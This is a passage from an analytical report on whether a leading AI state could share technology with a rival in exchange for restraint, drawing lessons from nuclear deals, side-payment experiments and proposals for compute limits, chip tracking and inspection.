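The fuel and the warheads moved in stages, so either side could have stopped if the other had failed to deliver. The security assurances, however, had to last for decades after Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

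Stafford and Trager think civilian nuclear assistance was an important inducement for Ukraine, and the fuel was a fair return for the uranium in the warheads. But the fuel did not replace any protection the warheads might have given Ukraine if it had gained control of them. Only the security assurances addressed that loss, and Russia, the most likely attacker, was one of the states that gave them. Nobody can know whether a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have escaped invasion, or even whether it could have kept the weapons through the 1990s. In 1994 Ukraine may well have been no worse off with the deal than without it, but its position relative to Russia depended on a promise that Russia later broke.

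### Sanctions relief for Iran

The Iran agreement of 14 July 2015 contained far more detailed protections against cheating. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran was enriching uranium, which can fuel a power station at low concentrations and a bomb at high ones. It agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. It also took down about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. American officials estimated that these steps increased the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

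Most sanctions relief came only on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA had confirmed these steps. Iran could sell oil freely again and regained access to funds frozen abroad. The US Treasury thought Iran could use about $50 billion of that money. Inspectors could follow uranium from the mine onwards, and a dispute over access to a suspicious site could last no more than 24 days.

The agreement also contained an unusual rule for withdrawing sanctions relief. If a participant complained to the UN Security Council of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. Iran had no comparable protection if the other side withdrew the relief without a breach. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018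 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. Iran's oil exports collapsed because foreign buyers and banks feared American penalties, even where their own governments still supported the deal.

Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month. Britain, France and Germany then used the complaint procedure, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September. On 18 October Iran declared that the agreement and its restrictions had ended.

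### Which payments could stop

When these deals failed, each side's losses depended on how much it had already handed over and whether the other side could undo its own concessions.

| Deal | Payments the giver could stop | Payments it could not take back | How the other side could undo its restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Future fuel and equipment | Training and knowledge | Leave on three months' notice |
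| Agreed Framework | Oil shipments, unfinished reactors | Oil already burnt | Restart the old reactor within weeks |
| Ukraine | Later fuel shipments, security assurances | Fuel already used | In practice, it could not |
| Iran | Permission to trade | Funds Iran had already spent | Reinstall centrifuges within months |

A payment that the giver can stop gives the recipient a reason to keep its promise, but only if the recipient trusts the giver to continue it. Ending the payments to North Korea and Iran also ended their restraint, within weeks in North Korea's case. Iran even gained from the lapse, because its research after 2019 taught its engineers to run more advanced centrifuges, and no new limits could remove that experience.

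An AI leader that hands over know-how cannot take it back, just as Ukraine could not take back its warheads, so a promise of good conduct in later years would be poor compensation. The leader would do better to ask for things it can keep, or to release the know-how in stages, as Ukraine did with the warheads. A leader that provides only hosted access can cut it off, as KEDO did with its oil, but a cutoff would free the rival to resume its own AI programme.

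### Safety devices and the secrets around them

A state sometimes wants its rival to have nuclear safety and security technology because an accident would hurt both, yet nuclear powers have shared it only some of the time. To explain why, Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Russia from the mid-1990s and Pakistan around the turn of the century. Ding argues that much depends on how complex the technology is.

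The early permissive action links that the United States described to the Soviet Union were locks simple enough to explain without revealing secrets. Later devices were part of the weapon's internal design, so to help a rival install one, American engineers would have had to explain how their own weapons worked, learn how the rival's worked, or both. Such help also requires repeated contact between scientists who trust one another, because it depends on practical skill that people pass on by working together.

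Russian and American weapons laboratories worked together in the 1990s, when Russia was poor, relations were good and scientists on both sides had begun visiting each other's sites. American and Chinese laboratories also started to work together, but they had stopped by 1999, amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. The United States spent about $100 million in Pakistan after 2001, mostly on equipment and training to guard nuclear sites. The Pakistani military kept American experts away from the weapons, partly because it feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons.

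Contact with China later resumed on less sensitive subjects. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes work from 2014 to 2020 between Stanford University and Chinese nuclear experts, including on security against nuclear terrorism. This work built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists. China and the United States also opened a joint centre for nuclear security near Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that helped host a meeting of experts there in July 2026, strategic competition had by then derailed the official work.

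Ding's argument suggests that the loss from sharing includes what each side learns during the transfer, as well as what the rival can do with the technology. A leader could publish a simple test for unsafe AI models and expose almost nothing. If it had to send engineers to help a rival build safeguards into a frontier model, they might reveal training methods in conversation, and the rival would have to show them its model. Compensation for this kind of help would have to cover secrets that neither side intended to trade.

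### Where the comparison with AI fails

Like AI, civilian nuclear technology has both peaceful and military uses and creates risks that cross borders. The biggest difference is that nuclear deals control a material. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger quantity of highly enriched uranium, and a state that has neither must build large plants or find a supplier. Iran gave up 11 tonnes of enriched uranium when it shipped them to Russia. A state that returned an AI model to its owner could keep a perfect copy on a few storage drives, and no inspector could be sure that it had not.

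Threatening to cut off supply is also less effective when the recipient has its own copy of an AI model. Reactor fuel runs out, so a country that depends on a foreign supplier must consider next year's delivery before it breaks a promise. A recipient can keep using a copied model indefinitely, although the model becomes outdated as others improve, which gives the leader some influence through the promise of newer versions.

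Trager draws a similar distinction for autonomous weapons. Their software spreads easily through copying, while building the hardware for large swarms may take the resources of a major power. Trager still thinks a regime that can punish offenders could greatly reduce the spread of both, but warns that destroying a capability is much harder than keeping it from spreading.

Chips are the closest thing in AI to the controlled items in a nuclear deal. They are hard to make, inspectors can count them, and they eventually wear out or become obsolete. An agreement could limit them much as the Iran agreement limited centrifuges. But a limit on chips would need regular revision, because AI training keeps getting more efficient, while the amount of material needed for a bomb changes slowly.

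Nuclear inspectors can also measure how far uranium is from weapons use. Uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent is reactor fuel, while uranium enriched to 90 per cent is suitable for a bomb. No equivalent measurement separates a civilian AI model from a military one, and a model that helps programmers repair software may also help them attack it. A state could comply fully with an agreement to use shared AI only for peaceful purposes and still grow stronger.

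## What statistics and experiments show about payments and linkage

In *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), the political scientist Paul Poast tested whether talks over a military alliance succeeded more often when a state also offered a trade deal. Poast combined a database of signed alliances with records of European states that had negotiated over an alliance but failed to reach one.

### Trade offers in alliance talks

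An invented example shows why the failures matter. Suppose states signed 56 alliances, 16 of which included trade terms. Either row of this table would produce those counts.

| | Talks with a trade offer | Talks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trade offers help | 16 of 20 succeed (80%) | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) |
| Trade offers hurt | 16 of 40 succeed (40%) | 40 of 60 succeed (67%) |

A historian who knows only the 56 treaties cannot tell which row is true.

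Even with the failures included, simply comparing success rates can mislead, because states may offer trade mainly to partners they already get on with. Poast therefore used *matching*, which compares each negotiation in which a state offered trade with similar negotiations that had no such offer. They might be similar, for instance, in the number of states taking part or the threat they faced. The estimated effect is the average difference in outcome between the matched cases.

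Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates that a trade offer raised the chance that talks between 1860 and 1945 would succeed by 36 percentage points. An increase of that size would raise a 40% chance of success to about 76%. The 2012 article covers the same years and describes the increase as substantial.

Matching can adjust only for what researchers can observe, and the data capture little of how badly a government wants an alliance. An eager government may both offer trade and give way on the military terms, in which case the 36-point estimate is too high. But negotiators may also offer trade when talks are going badly, which would concentrate the offers in the hardest cases and make the estimate too low.

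Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, treated each group of negotiating states as a single case, whatever its size. Statistical studies of international relations usually compare pairs of states, so an alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy would count as three successes, one for each pair.

The same article found that trade offers had no positive effect on alliance talks between 1815 and 1859. One possible reason is that European governments built their network of commercial treaties only after Britain and France signed the Cobden-Chevalier treaty in 1860, so earlier offers may have been worth less or harder to believe. The same kind of offer failed in one period and worked in the next, which is a reason for caution about applying either result to chips and AI models.

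### Whether linked treaties were better kept

A linked issue might also give a state a reason to keep an agreement after signing it. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) tests this by studying *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. Belgium was one after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. Rivals are prone to invade such a state, so its allies have a strong reason to desert it.

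Compared with buffer states in other alliances, those whose alliances included trade provisions were exploited less often by allies violating the terms, were attacked less by outside states, and more often escaped invasion and occupation. Poast argues that if linkage can hold an alliance together for buffer states, it should help in nearly any setting.

That conclusion is too strong for a bargain over AI. A buffer state worries that a stronger ally will abandon it, and a trade clause gives the ally something to lose by doing so. An AI leader worries that the other side will grow strong enough to ignore the agreement, which allies of buffer states had little reason to fear. The allies who agreed to trade clauses also might have defended the buffer state anyway, because they already valued it as a market.

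The larger difficulty is that prospective allies want each other to be strong, at least against their common enemy. Suppose a trade concession costs one state 1 and brings its partner 5. If the partner is an ally that spends a fifth of its gain on the common defence, that spending makes up for the first state's loss. If the partner is a rival, and the first state gives the gap the same weight as its own gains (k = 1 in Grieco's formula), the concession is worth −1 − 6 = −7 to it. So an offer that improves the chance of an alliance may be one no state would make to a rival. The states in Poast's data had also chosen to discuss an alliance, which rivals rarely do.

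Trade negotiations are a little closer to rivalry, since each side is defending its own industries. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed American negotiations with Japan and Europe over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. Japan and Europe both opened their farm markets further when a formal negotiation tied agriculture to industrial goods. The link helped overcome resistance at home by giving industrial exporters a reason to oppose the farm lobby, since their own access to foreign markets now depended on the result. The formal setting made the link more believable because neither government could easily drop the part it disliked.

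Japan and most of the European countries were American allies, so these talks did not put anyone's security at risk. But the domestic effect could carry over to AI. A government that wants to share a model with a rival may find more support in its legislature if the same agreement opens a market for its farmers or aircraft makers. The shared model would still be just as useful to the rival.

### Whether civilian nuclear aid helped build bombs

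When a leader offers technology in return for restraint, the technology may strengthen the programme it is meant to stop. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of civilian nuclear technology is a test case.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is free of it.

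Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the technical help that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives its members for peaceful purposes. They found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received help with the fuel cycle, the processes that make reactor fuel and deal with it after use. Such help is one way that states without nuclear weapons receive the cooperation the treaty promises them, so the study comes close to testing that inducement directly.

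Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied more dangerous transfers, such as weapon designs, highly enriched uranium and the plants that produce bomb material. Of the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, three (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received such help. Kroenig found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, after controlling for other factors affecting a state's ability and desire to build them. States above a certain level of industrial development were also more likely to acquire them.

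Kroenig argues that such help matters because the recipient can skip the design stage, learn from people who have already made the mistakes, spend less, and finish before other countries have time to stop it. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists, and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and later China for help, could not get it from either, and never built a bomb.

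These transfers also spread beyond their first recipient. The Soviet Union supplied China with parts for enrichment and plutonium plants between 1958 and 1960, partly because it wanted its ally to be able to deter an American attack. China tested a bomb in 1964, and by 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on their border. China supplied Pakistan in the 1980s, and Pakistan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. A price based only on China's gain in 1958 would have left out most of these later effects. An AI leader that hands over know-how or model weights runs the same risk, and would need either a larger payment or an enforceable ban on passing them on.

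### The selection problem in the nuclear studies

In other work, Fuhrmann found that states give civilian nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to build ties with states that share their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. A state that shares an enemy with its supplier already faces at least one dangerous opponent, so it may want a bomb whether or not anyone helps it.

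Suppose that 100 states face a serious threat and 100 do not. Twenty per cent of the threatened states seek a bomb, as do 5 per cent of the others, and aid has no effect on either rate. If suppliers help 80 of the threatened states and 20 of the others, 17 of the 100 recipients will seek a bomb, compared with 8 of the 100 states that got no help, so aid will appear to roughly double the risk.

Threat alone doesn't explain Fuhrmann's result, because help seemed to matter most among states that were under threat. But threats vary in severity, and a state that has secretly decided to build a bomb has a strong reason to ask for a reactor. Allies under a superpower's protection receive a lot of help but have less need for their own weapons, which would bias the result in the other direction by hiding some of the harm that aid does.

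Kroenig's cases are also limited as evidence about bargains, because in the French and Soviet cases the supplier was helping a friend become stronger, not paying for restraint. Kroenig reports that states are more likely to give sensitive help to a country with which they share an enemy, and less likely the more powerful they are compared with the recipient. With only nine acquisitions to explain, one or two unusual countries can change a statistical result substantially.

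Other scholars doubt that civilian nuclear programmes are dangerous overall. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* accepts that an energy programme adds to a country's technical ability, but argues that it also creates political obstacles to proliferation, because outsiders are more likely to notice a weapons programme and the country has more to lose from sanctions. Statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also produced conflicting findings about its effect, according to CSIS, a research institute in Washington.

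Both sides could be right about different kinds of help. A power station that runs on imported fuel makes its owner dependent on the fuel supplier, while training and fuel-cycle technology give the recipient skills it keeps. Hosted access to an AI model and lessons in how to train one differ in the same way.

### Small payments that continue

States have paid rivals for restraint too rarely to provide a large sample, so *Side Payments in World Politics* (Kapstein 2025) draws mostly on game theory and environmental agreements. In a typical case, a rich country offers a poorer one money to make up for the growth it would lose by cutting emissions. Industrial countries have so far paid out billions less than they promised, and recipients have grown sceptical.

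Kapstein concludes that a side payment is best thought of as a flow, because a country may need a continuing reason to stay in an agreement. The payments will probably be small, since a government that expects to pay for years will prefer modest sums. According to Princeton SPIA's summary of the findings, payments work best when the two sides want different things from the negotiation. They may fail when a country can benefit from an agreement without joining it, or when either government lacks credibility.

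Rivals in AI meet these conditions only in part. In a climate deal, one government puts more weight on emissions and the other on growth, so a payment gives each more of what it wants. Two states competing for the lead in AI want the same thing, but a payment can still help if one of them cares more about accidents, for example, or export earnings. The loss from sharing a frontier model may also be large, while the payments a rival can credibly promise are small, which is a further reason for a leader to share in small steps.

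*Buying Allies* uses declassified records and interviews to trace payments to states that sent troops to coalition wars from Korea to Afghanistan. The most likely recipients were states that could not afford to take part, states whose contribution seemed critical, and states that saw a chance to get something in return. States in the last group might have sent troops for less, or for nothing, but the payer has trouble telling them from states that need the money. Comparing paid and unpaid partners would therefore reveal little about how much cooperation the money bought.

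### Paying an opponent not to compete

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by deciding who may offer a payment and whether it binds. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, did this with 104 American undergraduates, who competed in pairs for a prize of 60 francs, an experimental currency. Each student's chance of winning equaled their share of the pair's total spending on the contest, and neither student got back what they spent. The contest has the same strategic structure as some patent races, so it somewhat resembles a technology race.

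A student who spends e₁ against an opponent who spends e₂ can expect to earn

60 × e₁/(e₁ + e₂) − e₁

If each student chooses the best reply to the other, each spends 15 and earns 15 on average, so together they waste half of the prize. They would do better if one paid the other to stay out.

Kimbrough and Sheremeta ran three versions of the game. In the first, students competed without payments. In the second, one student could offer the other a payment before competing, and an opponent who accepted had to stay out. In the third, the opponent could accept the payment and still compete. Standard theory predicts that a binding offer of 15 will end every conflict, since the opponent can expect no more from competing. It also predicts that nobody will offer anything if the opponent can still compete after accepting.

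| Average result | No payments | Binding payments | Non-binding payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | – | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Conflicts avoided | 0% | 68% | 14% |
| Earnings of the student who could offer | 0.7 | 22.7 | 4.7 |
| Earnings of the opponent | 0.7 | 20.1 | 14.0 |
| Joint earnings predicted by theory | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Actual joint earnings | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |

Without payments, the students spent nearly twice as much as the theory predicts and wasted almost the whole prize. Binding payments recovered most of that loss. Non-binding payments did not prevent most conflicts, but they still raised earnings. About two-thirds of the non-binding offers were above zero, even though the opponent was free to cheat.

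The earnings rows also show that when payments were unenforceable, both students earned more than they would have without payments, but the one who could offer a payment finished 9.3 francs behind the opponent, after starting level. With binding payments, the same student finished 2.6 francs ahead. A state that cared only about its own total would welcome either arrangement, but one that also cared about its rival's total might prefer to offer nothing when it could not enforce the deal.

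Kimbrough and Sheremeta also calculated that 87 per cent of the savings from binding payments came from avoided conflicts. With non-binding payments the figure was 39 per cent, and the rest came from students who still competed but spent less. These shares depend on how an avoided conflict is valued. They valued it at what students in the same version of the experiment spent when they did compete. Using the spending of students who had no chance to pay raises the shares to about 96 and 49 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, *Make him an offer he can't refuse* (2010), gave 98 and 49 per cent. On all these figures, binding payments produced savings mainly by preventing conflict, while at least half of the savings from non-binding payments came from making conflict milder.

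### Why some refused a good offer

Opponents turned down 32.5 per cent of binding offers. The refused offers averaged 23.3 francs, while opponents could expect to earn about 3.5 francs by competing instead. They accepted only 17 per cent of offers up to 20 francs, 69 per cent of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40.

Some of the students who refused offers may have enjoyed winning. Students who made low offers when proposing also refused more often when responding, which suggests that a few preferred a contest to a settlement. Others probably objected to an unequal division, particularly since chance had decided who could make the offer. In many bargaining experiments, people give up money to avoid accepting a share they consider unfair.

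This matters for models such as Kennard and colleagues', in which the state making the offer takes the entire gain. The equivalent offer in the experiment was 15 francs, and most students refused offers of about that size. If a leader tried to collect the whole gain from sharing AI, its rival might refuse the deal out of resentment.

Higher offers kept more opponents out of the contest, even when nothing bound the recipient to stay out. Opponents stayed out after 9 per cent of non-binding offers up to 20 francs, 33 per cent of those between 20 and 40, and 46 per cent of those above 40. More than half of recipients therefore broke the bargain even at the highest offers. Students who made generous offers were also more likely to stay out when paid, so non-binding payments seem to have worked largely because some people are willing to keep an unenforceable promise.

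### When people care who gains more

The experiment measured how people respond to payments but was not designed to measure how much they minded an opponent's gain. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, studied that with a survey and a repeated game. How much people minded varied with their own beliefs, who the opponent was and the situation. Many followed neither the realist rule of seeking relative gains nor the liberal rule of seeking absolute gains. Some wanted equal shares, for example, and some changed rules as circumstances changed.

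The rules lead to very different payments. In an earlier example, the leader gained 2 from sharing AI and the laggard gained 10. If the laggard paid the leader 4, each would gain 6.

| What the leader cares about | Payment it would require |
|---|---|
| Its own gain | None |
| The two states' combined gain | None |
| Equal gains | Exactly 4 |
| Its gain compared with the laggard's | At least 4 |
| The laggard's gain | None |

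Rousseau's results support the idea that k, the weight on the gap in Grieco's formula, depends on the opponent, but they also suggest that k can change from one decision to the next. In one pattern, people compared their gains with the opponent's but looked only at their own result when they stood to lose something. If governments behave the same way, a leader might ask for less compensation for a method that prevents accidents than for one that speeds up research, even if the rival would learn as much from either. The early permissive action links fit this pattern.

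This change of attitude does not alter what the rival can do with the technology. An official who thinks of a transfer as accident prevention may overlook that it also helps a military programme. Rousseau's findings are therefore better evidence of whether a government would accept a deal than of whether the gap would stay the same.

### From students to states

The students in Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment earned $22 on average, including a $20 fee for turning up. They were paid for only five of the 30 rounds they played, and the prize in each of those five was worth $2. Refusing the average rejected offer therefore cost a student about 11 cents in expected earnings. People may be much less willing to act on a sense of fairness or a desire to win when national security is at stake.

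Higher stakes do not necessarily make governments more accommodating, though. A leader who accepts a humiliating share has to defend it at home, as Admiral Kato had to defend a 60 per cent fleet to Japanese naval officers. Officials may also refuse a good offer because the public will bear most of the loss.

The most useful laboratory evidence is the difference between the versions of the game. Students avoided 68 per cent of conflicts when payments were binding and 14 per cent when they were not. They came from the same university and competed for the same prize, so the difference probably reflects whether a payment was binding. States have no experimenter to enforce their deals, so they are closer to the non-binding version. But states deal with the same rival year after year, whereas the students met a new, anonymous partner in each round and could neither punish a cheat nor earn a reputation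 for honesty. Kimbrough and Sheremeta left open how repeated play with one partner, conversation or unequal power would change the results.

The prize was also the same in every round, and each pair began with equal chances. A student who took 26 francs to stay out was no stronger in the next contest, whereas an AI laggard that receives a model, or the money to train one, may be stronger for years. The experiment does not show what the leader should charge for that lasting gain.

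## Designs for an AI bargain: restricted access, compute limits and inspection

Nobody knows how to price a gain that may last for years, so most designs for AI agreements are meant to reduce the recipient's gain instead. They restrict what the recipient gets or how much computing power it can use, and add inspections to check that it complies.

### What the proposals offer, and to whom

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues divide AI benefit sharing into three kinds. A state can share the *resources* for building AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and training methods. It can share *access* to finished systems, for instance through an app or by publishing a model. Or it can share the *proceeds*, such as part of the profits its AI companies make or the tax they pay.

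Most of these ideas concern countries that are not rivals. Dennis and colleagues focus mainly on low- and middle-income countries, which could grow faster and gain more say over the technology they depend on. They also expect leading states to share for strategic reasons, such as winning partners to help enforce export controls. *Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions a similar plan, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which members of a coalition, probably led by the United States, would receive benefits to offset the burden of regulating AI. A leader has little reason to fear that such partners will overtake it, so it does not need compensation for a relative loss.

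Sharing resources with a rival is the most dangerous of the three options, because the rival can use the chips and training methods to build better models than the leader agreed to share. Sharing proceeds transfers no technology, but the rival can spend the money on chips and engineers. Justen notes that a very large, irrevocable grant starts to look like a transfer of power.

Access is the easiest to restrict, but a rival with a strong AI industry may not want what the leader is willing to offer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, the one-generation-old American model that Justen suggests offering may be no better than what China already has. The leader would have to offer something close to its best model, or something the rival cannot easily make.

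Justen suggests a narrower deal for competitors, in which the United States could share specialised models that mainly help with defence in return for a commitment to stop certain high-risk AI development and not to steal model weights. Help in detecting a new virus probably adds little to a rival's ability to attack. But Justen's list of defensive technologies also includes missile defence, and Moscow feared Reagan's missile shield because a well-defended state can attack more safely.

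Justen also suggests offering the rival a say in how the leader tests and uses its models. The leader would give up little by granting an advisory role, but a right to block decisions would transfer real power to the rival. A rival giving up its own programme might still insist on that right, since the leader could otherwise break the agreement and keep sole control of the technology.

### Hosted access or weights

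The leader can withdraw hosted access, but it can't take back a model's weights once it has shared them. Hosted access also requires the recipient to send its questions to the leader's computers, where the leader may be able to read them. A ministry that used the model for weapons research or tax records would expose both to its rival. With the weights, the recipient works in private and can study and alter the model. Hosted access therefore helps protect the leader's advantage by limiting what the recipient learns about the model, and it can give the leader intelligence about the recipient.

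Even if a rival can only send questions to the leader's model, it can gain some of the model's capability by training on the answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distillation, which transfers capabilities from a larger model to a smaller one, among the ways to get around limits on training. The leader can restrict the number of questions, but the rival can still use the helpful answers it receives as training data.

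The recipient, in turn, worries that the leader will secretly substitute a weaker model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods. Such a proof would show the recipient that it was getting the model it had bargained for, but the leader could still read its questions or cut off its access.

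A rival may refuse a bargain simply because it fears being cut off. Suppose access is worth 10 a year to the laggard, but it loses 30 if the leader ends the service after the laggard has closed its own AI programme. The laggard will accept only if it puts the chance of a cut-off that year below 25 per cent. If it keeps its programme ready to restart, and so loses only 10 from a cut-off, it can accept a chance of up to 50 per cent. Justen recommends a similar arrangement, in which China would halt parts of its programme without dismantling them. However, keeping the programme ready also makes the laggard's restraint easier to reverse, so the leader gets less for what it shares.

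Special hardware might eventually allow a compromise, in which the laggard runs a sealed copy of the model in its own data centre.

| | Hosted by the leader | Weights handed over | Sealed copy in the laggard's data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the leader end access? | Yes, at once | No | Yes, if the copy needs a licence that the leader renews |
| Can the leader read the laggard's questions? | Usually | No | Not if the seal also keeps the leader out |
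| Can the laggard study or alter the model? | Only through its answers | Yes | Only through its answers, if the seal holds |

### What a compute limit does

A compute limit can preserve part of the leader's advantage even when both states have the same model. Suppose the leader has enough chips to run a million copies, the laggard has enough for 100,000, and each copy does as much work in a day as one engineer. A project that needs 10 million engineer-days of work takes the leader 10 days and the laggard 100.

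But each of the laggard's copies is as capable as each of the leader's. If one copy can finish a task in a day, both states can finish it in a day. The compute limit therefore matters most for work that needs huge numbers of copies, such as running thousands of experiments at once. It gives little protection against anything dangerous that a few copies can do.

Each extra copy may also add less output as the number of copies grows. If output rises with the square root of the number of copies, the leader would need a hundred times as many copies as its rival to produce ten times as much. The same compute limit could therefore preserve the gap in one field and fall far short of preserving it in another.

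Most draft agreements cap *training*, the computing work that creates a model. A laggard that has received a finished model does not need to train it, so a cap on training would hardly reduce what it gains from using the model. To compensate the leader for sharing, a compute limit would have to cover the chips that run the model.

Some proposals would let the recipient have many chips but restrict how fast they can exchange data, so that the chips could run a model to answer questions but not train a large one together. Ansari considers such chips speculative and notes that the restriction is becoming less effective. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections.

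### Why a fixed ceiling erodes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that limits AI training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. The treaty would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

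The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms and data cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²³ in two years. After just over four years it would take less than 10²², so anyone could train it without supervision. If the ceiling stayed at 10²⁴ for five years, a permitted run could by then produce a model that would have needed 243 times as many operations when the treaty began.

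Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled about two years of average progress by itself. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They admit that limiting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

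Negotiators could lower the ceiling on the laggard's computing power every year, but few laggards would agree to that. Negotiators could instead cap the laggard's computing power at a share of the leader's. This ratio would still reflect the two states' relative AI capabilities if both learned of a better algorithm, but not if the laggard found one and kept it secret.

### Counting and locating chips

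A limit on chips is easier to check than a limit on ideas because so few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The parties to an agreement could register each chip at the factory and track it to an approved data centre. The register would also have to include chips from the laggard's own factories.

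Inspectors can then compare the register with what they find. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend checking the serial numbers of a random sample. If 500 of a data centre's 10,000 registered chips are missing, checking 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. Inspectors also have to check that the machines work, since American prosecutors have accused smugglers of presenting dummy servers for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but intrusive and expensive, and video inspections as cheaper but easier to fake.

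Chips can also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded request and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delays. An unpowered chip, such as one stored in a warehouse, does not reply at all.

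Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not intrusive, but new. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes measuring tiny manufacturing differences in each chip before it is sold, so that the server can check whether the right chip has replied.

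Whether manufacturers could do this soon depends partly on politics. A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, gave to *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had told him privately that it could carry out the checks. Nvidia's trade association had called them "potentially infeasible". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

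### How large a secret data centre could be

A register cannot include chips that a state hid before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that others can still find most hidden sites with computing power equal to 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. A site equivalent to 1,000 has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and one equivalent to 100 fits in a shipping container.

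The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state tries to conceal a data centre, others cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

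How serious this is depends on the ceiling. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a strict limit on training runs, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If its chips reach half that speed, a hidden site would need the following times to complete a run at each end of the range.

| Hidden site (H100-equivalents) | Run of 10²⁴ operations | Run of 10²⁷ operations |
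|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 64 years |
| 100 | 8 months | 640 years |
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |

A high ceiling on training compute is fairly easy to enforce but allows training on the scale of recent frontier models. A low ceiling restricts much more, but a small secret site can exceed it in days. This is why Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

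A secret site matters less when the limit on the laggard's total computing power is generous. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents adds 1 per cent to a permitted total of a million, but 50 per cent to a total of 20,000. A leader that demands a very tight limit may therefore be less certain of the size of its lead than one that accepts a looser limit.

### Hardware that enforces agreed rules

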